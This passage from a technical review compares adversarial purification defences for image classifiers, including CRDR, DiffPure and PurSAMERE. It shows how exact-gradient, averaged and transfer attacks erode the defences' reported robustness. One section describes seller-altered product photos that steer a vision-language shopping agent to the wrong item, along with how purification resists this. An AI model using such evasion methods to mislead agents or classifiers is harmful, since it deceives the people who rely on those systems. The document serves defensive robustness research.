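| HiFiC | 61.5% | 59.5% | 11.8% | 44.7% | 24.0% |
| JPEG | 70.3% | 65.7% | 8.7% | 18.7% | 5.2% |
| CRDR, low realism | 46.0% | 44.9% | 16.3% | 39.4% | 29.0% |
| CRDR, high realism | 61.7% | 59.8% | 35.9% | 56.4% | 47.6% |

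Hyperprior's gradients are useless to an attacker. The white-box attack did not lower accuracy, while the attack that ignored the compressor lowered it by 30 points. When the researchers ran 400 steps with random numbers in place of Hyperprior's gradient, accuracy was 79.2%, compared with 78.9% with the real gradient. Testing only with white-box PGD would therefore have made the defence look extraordinarily strong, although an attack using the imitation's gradient reduces its accuracy to 1%.

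For CRDR, by contrast, the strongest of these attacks uses its own gradient, and the high-realism setting more than doubles accuracy under it. The researchers conclude that realism itself makes the system harder to attack, and they ran several checks for faulty gradients. A 400-step attack with a budget of 16/255 reduced high-realism CRDR's accuracy to 1.3%, so the gradients do lead to adversarial examples when the budget is large enough. The standard deviation of the loss around an attacked image, a measure of its unevenness, was 0.05 for the classifier alone, 0.33 with CRDR at low realism and 0.32 at high realism. Greater realism therefore did not make the gradients less reliable, although CRDR at either setting made the loss about six times as uneven as it was for the classifier alone.

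The number of attack steps matters more than the main comparison suggests. These results are for CRDR at 4/255, on 5,000 images:

| PGD steps | Low realism | High realism |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16.2% | 36.1% |
| 50 | 9.4% | 23.3% |
| 100 | 8.2% | 20.8% |
| 400 | 7.7% | 19.2% |

Testing with only ten attack steps overstated the robustness of both versions by a factor of about two, but accuracy levels off as more steps are added. Part of the remaining gap between the versions comes from clean accuracy, which is 62.0% at high realism and 46.1% at low realism. After 400 steps, the high-realism system still correctly classifies 31% of the images it got right when clean, compared with 17% for the low-realism system. Realism therefore seems to help against this attack as well as on clean images.

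The paper also compares CRDR's 35.9% with 33.2% for an adversarially trained network, both under ten-step attacks. CRDR would probably do worse than that network at 400 steps, because longer attacks usually do little extra damage to adversarially trained classifiers. When the researchers put CRDR in front of 11 leading classifiers from RobustBench, it made all of them less accurate.

### How DiffPure cleans an image

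A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images at many noise levels. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, turned one trained on clean images into the purifier DiffPure. It works as follows:

1. Scale the input $x_a$ down slightly and add Gaussian noise $\epsilon$:

$$x(t^*)=\sqrt{\alpha(t^*)}\,x_a+\sqrt{1-\alpha(t^*)}\,\epsilon.$$

2. Use the diffusion model to estimate which direction leads to more probable images at the current noise level.
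3. Move a little way in that direction and add a small amount of fresh noise.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 at lower and lower noise levels, then pass the result to the classifier.

The time $t^*$ sets the amount of noise, and $\alpha$ falls from 1 towards 0 as $t^*$ grows. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, describe a typical schedule of 1,000 noising steps. After 100 steps, the image keeps about 95% of its contrast, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.32 if pixel values run from −1 to 1. An 8/255 perturbation measures 0.06 on that scale, so the noise is about five times as large and hides most of it. Object outlines survive because they extend over many pixels.

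Nie and colleagues proved that the distribution of noisy clean images and the distribution of noisy adversarial images never move apart as the noise increases. Noise therefore tends to wash out the attack, but it also washes out the class. The theorem does not say whether the two distributions are close enough at the $t^*$ the defender has chosen. Their second theorem bounds the distance between the purified image and the clean original:

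$$\lVert\hat x(0)-x\rVert\le\lVert\epsilon_a\rVert+\sqrt{e^{2\gamma(t^*)}-1}\,C_\delta+\gamma(t^*)\,C_s.$$

Here $\epsilon_a$ is the attacker's perturbation, $\gamma$ grows with $t^*$, and $C_\delta$ and $C_s$ do not depend on $t^*$. The bound is smallest at $t^*=0$, which means no purification, so it explains why too much noise is harmful but not why purification works. Evidence that purification works has to come from testing it against attacks.

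DiffPure is closely related to the denoising autoencoder, which also moves an image toward higher probability. The autoencoder does this in one pass, whereas DiffPure takes many small steps, starting at a high noise level. DiffPure also discards information by adding noise instead of compressing the image into a small code, so the defender can change the strength of the cleaning without retraining.

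### Why the gradient is expensive

Kang, Song and Li (2023) point out in *DiffAttack* that DiffPure runs a U-Net with tens of layers hundreds of times, so its gradient has to pass through thousands of layers. The gradient can shrink to almost nothing or become enormous, and it changes with every random draw. Ordinary backpropagation also stores the intermediate results of every layer, and these soon exceed a graphics card's memory.

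Nie and colleagues avoided the memory problem with the adjoint method, which gets the gradient by solving a second equation instead of storing the steps. This gradient is exact in theory, but computers solve the equation only approximately, and the errors can spoil the gradient. Lee and Kim found an example in SODEF, a purification method that does not use diffusion. The defended system had 57.8% robust accuracy against attacks using adjoint gradients, but only 49.3% against attacks using directly computed gradients. The classifier alone had 53.7%, so the defence was making it weaker.

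Du, Hill and Cai (2026) solve the memory problem more simply in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*. They keep only the image from each purification step and recompute everything else when they need it. This roughly doubles the running time, but the memory needed for the gradient calculation no longer grows with the number of steps, and the gradients are exact.

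### The same benchmark from 2022 to 2026

All results in the next table are for DiffPure in front of a 28-layer Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10, with an L-infinity budget of 8/255.

| Study | Attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues, 2022 | AutoAttack, adjoint gradients | 70.64% |
| Lee and Kim, 2023 | PGD, adjoint gradients | 74.38% |
| Lee and Kim, 2023 | PGD, direct gradients through a purifier with fewer steps | 46.84% |
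| Kang and colleagues, 2023 | Attack that also disrupts the intermediate images | 46.88% |
| Du and colleagues, 2026 | Self-adjusting PGD, exact gradients, one purification per image | 45.69% |
| Du and colleagues, 2026 | The same attack, result averaged over 50 purifications | 42.75% |

DiffPure did not change over these four years. Lee and Kim's two rows also use the same kind of attack, and better gradients alone account for a 27.5-point difference. When Nie and colleagues published DiffPure, it beat adversarial training on CIFAR-10 by up to 5.44 points. At about 43%, it is now well behind adversarially trained Wide ResNets, which score above 60%.

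In the ADBM study, Li and colleagues found a similar decline, to 45.83%. They also list an intermediate figure of 51.13% under Lee and Kim's method, but that figure is probably for a different classifier from the one in the table.

PGD with gradients averaged over random draws is a stronger test of diffusion purifiers than AutoAttack, although AutoAttack usually does more damage than ordinary PGD. With Lee and Kim's better gradients, DiffPure scored 63.60% under AutoAttack and 46.84% under the averaged PGD attack. Dou and colleagues attribute such gaps to obfuscated gradients, and recent studies of diffusion purifiers have adopted the averaged attack.

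BPDA with the identity gradient is even weaker. In Du and colleagues' tests, it left DiffPure with 86.1% accuracy, while an otherwise similar attack using exact gradients left 41.8%. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* gives a likely reason, which is that the identity is a poor substitute for a diffusion purifier. Simple filters and JPEG return nearly the image they receive, but a diffusion purifier makes structured changes even to clean images.

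Exact gradients were even more effective against a purifier that takes 1,500 small random steps towards images to which a trained network assigns a high probability. Its designers had reported 54.9% under BPDA. Du and colleagues trained a smoother version of the network because the original was unsuitable for gradient attacks. The smoother version scored 49.8% under BPDA but 6.1% under exact gradients, so nearly all of its apparent robustness came from the difficulty of calculating the gradient.

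Randomness also distorts the measurements. Du and colleagues attacked DiffPure three times on the same 60 images and purified each result once. Accuracy ranged from 48.3% to 58.3%. When they averaged over 50 purifications, the range narrowed to 55.0%–58.3%. An experimenter who keeps purifying an attacked image and stops at the first mistake will overcount the attack's successes. When Du and colleagues re-tested Kang and colleagues' attack, DiffPure's accuracy was 61.6%, compared with the published 46.88%. Some reported accuracies are therefore too low, although the larger errors in this literature have made the defence look stronger than it is.

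Their main test used 510 images, so sampling error is about four points either way. The best estimates from 2023 and 2026 are not clearly different, and DiffPure's true accuracy against current attacks of this kind is probably in the low or mid 40s. Fewer teams have tested DiffPure on ImageNet at 4/255. There, attacks using exact gradients reduced its accuracy from a published 40.9% to 22% with a ResNet-50 and from 44.4% to 34% with a Wide ResNet. Those tests used only 100 images.

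### A purifier without randomness

The designers of *PurSAMERE* removed the randomness instead of averaging over it. Their purifier searches near the input for an image that changes as little as possible, on average, when noise is added and a denoiser $D_\sigma$ removes it. It minimises the expected reconstruction error

$$R(x;\sigma)=\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\,\mathbb E_\xi\Big[\lVert x-D_\sigma(x+\sigma\xi)\rVert_2^2\Big],$$

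where $\xi$ is Gaussian noise. The noise samples stay the same for every run, so the same input always gives the same output. The search also favours images whose neighbours have low errors too, to avoid isolated minima caused by flaws in the denoiser.

For small $\sigma$ and images with $d$ values, the error is approximately

$$R(x;\sigma)\approx d+\sigma^2\lVert s(x)\rVert_2^2+2\sigma^2\,\mathrm{tr}\big(\nabla s(x)\big),\qquad s(x)=\nabla\log p(x).$$

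The middle term is zero wherever the probability density is flat, which includes valleys as well as peaks. The last term distinguishes them. In one dimension, if $\nabla s$ is −4 at a peak and 4 at the bottom of a valley, $R$ is $1-8\sigma^2$ at the peak and $1+8\sigma^2$ in the valley, so the search favours the peak. A plain autoencoder's reconstruction error does not distinguish peaks from valleys, which is why it could be small halfway between two arms of a spiral, where there were no data.

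On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the system had 85.7% clean accuracy and 69.1% accuracy under a 20-step attack by someone who knew the fixed noise samples. The paper lists four versions of diffusion purification whose accuracy fell to between 5.0% and 39.2% when the attacker knew their random numbers. Real attackers would rarely know these numbers in advance, but the low scores suggest that some diffusion purifiers owe most of their robustness to their unpredictable noise.

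The attack on PurSAMERE used BPDA with the identity gradient, so the 69.1% is not comparable with the exact-gradient results. The same method made DiffPure look twice as robust as it did under exact gradients. PurSAMERE also takes 232 steps, one for each noise level. Its accuracy under attack rises from 48.2% to 69.1% when the search can move an L2 distance of 3 from the input instead of 2. The wider search may clean the image better, but it also makes the identity a worse approximation of the purifier. An exact-gradient attack would show which effect is larger, and Du and colleagues' method should make one feasible.

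Audio research has the same gap. In *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection*, Kayhan and Yan (2026) purify a recording lightly, measure how much a fake-speech detector's score changes, and purify strongly only if the change is large. Their test against an attacker who knows the defence also relies on the identity gradient.

### Attacks that transfer between purifiers

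An attacker may not need a purifier's gradient to attack it. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* tests eight purifiers in front of the same ResNet-50: two simple filters, JPEG and five diffusion purifiers, including DiffPure. The researchers computed untargeted adversarial examples on a ninth, a diffusion purifier with only three denoising steps, then used them against the other eight. The perturbation budget was 4/255 on ImageNet-style photographs.

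| Purifier under attack | Examples computed on the classifier alone | Computed through a mean filter | Computed through the short diffusion purifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean filter | 31.4% | 100.0% (white-box) | 94.2% |
| JPEG | 19.4% | 35.8% | 82.2% |
| DiffPure | 6.0% | 7.4% | 63.6% |
| ContrastDiff | 5.0% | 8.8% | 58.0% |

The cells give attack success rates. Examples computed through the short diffusion purifier succeeded 79.5% of the time, averaged over all eight purifiers. Examples computed through the mean filter succeeded 44.4% of the time against one diffusion purifier, MimicDiffusion, but at most 13.2% of the time against the other four diffusion purifiers. Success therefore depends greatly on which purifier the attacker uses as a stand-in. The researchers suggest that perturbations that survive a strong purifier tend to survive the rest, whereas a stronger purifier would remove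 many kinds of perturbation that survive a weak one.

DiffPure's 63.6% is not far from the result of a white-box attack. Du and colleagues' ImageNet accuracies imply that an attack using exact gradients succeeded on about 71% of the images that DiffPure and a ResNet-50 classified correctly when clean. The studies used different images and settings, so the closeness may be partly luck. Still, an owner can't rely on the computation needed for DiffPure's gradients as protection if an attacker can achieve most of the same success with a purifier that needs much less computation. Choosing a purifier at random for each image would not help much either, because the same examples fool most of the family.

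The attacker in this test knew the classifier, which was the same throughout. The results therefore show what happens when only the purifier is secret, not when the attacker has to guess both.

### Screens read by AI agents

Purifiers now have a use beyond classification, which is protecting AI agents that read a screenshot and act on it. A seller could alter a product photograph so that the agent picks the wrong item. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested this on simulated shop pages with five products each. The agent used Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model that processes images and text. The attacker could change the photograph of one wrong product by up to 64/255, which is visible, though people could still recognise the products.

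One comparison covered JPEG compression and added noise alongside diffusion purifiers, including a four-step version of Divide-and-Conquer. A fair comparison requires similar clean accuracy, since any purifier can remove more of an attack by destroying more of the image. The first three defences below each lowered accuracy on unaltered pages by between 3.0 and 3.4 points, and the stronger diffusion setting lowered it by 5.3.

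| Defence | Attacker unaware of the defence | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG, quality 60 | 40.0% | 8.3% |
| Added noise | 39.6% | 12.1% |
| Divide-and-Conquer, four steps | 87.5% | 57.5% |
| The same with more noise | 89.2% | 80.8% |

Each cell is the share of 60 attacked pages on which the agent chose the right product. Lin and colleagues call the unaware attacker "grey-box", but the usual term is "oblivious". JPEG's protection almost vanishes against an attacker who accounts for it, while diffusion purification keeps a clear advantage. With so few pages, the true rate behind the 57.5% could plausibly be anywhere between 45% and 70%.

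Stronger attacks would probably also lower the diffusion results. Each attack ran for 60 steps and averaged two noise draws per step, whereas Dou and colleagues used 200 steps and 20 draws on much smaller images. Lin and colleagues therefore describe their adaptive figures as upper bounds.

Screenshots, unlike small photographs, can lose readable text when a purifier shrinks them. The official Divide-and-Conquer pipeline shrinks every input to 256 by 256 pixels. On photographs containing text, this made small lettering unreadable and lowered the agent's accuracy by 35.7 points before any attack. When Lin and colleagues instead purified overlapping tiles at full resolution and took a vote over 20 runs, accuracy fell by 4.0 points. Purifying only the less important parts of the page would not solve the problem, because the agent relies on the same product photographs and lettering that the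 attacker alters.

### Two explanations for the remaining accuracy

DiffPure keeps more than 40% accuracy on CIFAR-10 after several years of attacks, and high-realism CRDR keeps 19% on ImageNet after 400 steps. *Keep It Real* argues that this robustness is real because a purifier that always returns a realistic picture leaves the attacker fewer usable perturbations, since they must survive both the cleaning and the reconstruction. CRDR's accuracy levelled off as the attack grew longer, and DiffPure's has changed little since 2023 even though different teams computed the gradients in different ways. In Li and colleagues' ADBM study, using fewer denoising steps with DDIM, a faster way of running a diffusion model, did not significantly change robustness, even though a shorter calculation should be easier to attack.

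The other explanation is that the attacks are still incomplete. The energy-based purifier also looked robust until someone computed its gradient properly. For high-realism CRDR, gradients borrowed from another realism setting worked slightly better than its own, leaving 21.2% accuracy instead of 23.9% after ten steps at 8/255. Attackers who know a purifier's random numbers also find many more adversarial examples, although randomness can give real protection when different draws have different weaknesses.

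An experiment could separate the explanations by varying the quality of the generative model and the number of denoising steps independently. The experimenter would train diffusion purifiers of several qualities and run each with several step counts, keeping the initial noise and clean accuracy as similar as possible. They would then attack each version using exact gradients, increasing the attack steps and noise draws until accuracy stopped falling, and also test it on adversarial examples made against the versions with fewer denoising steps.

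If realism is responsible, robust accuracy should rise with the quality of the model and change little when the calculation is shortened. If difficult gradients are responsible, the shorter versions should be easier to break, and adversarial examples made against them should also fool the longer versions on images where attacking the longer versions directly had failed. The CRDR tests varied realism and the ADBM tests varied the number of steps, but neither study varied both.
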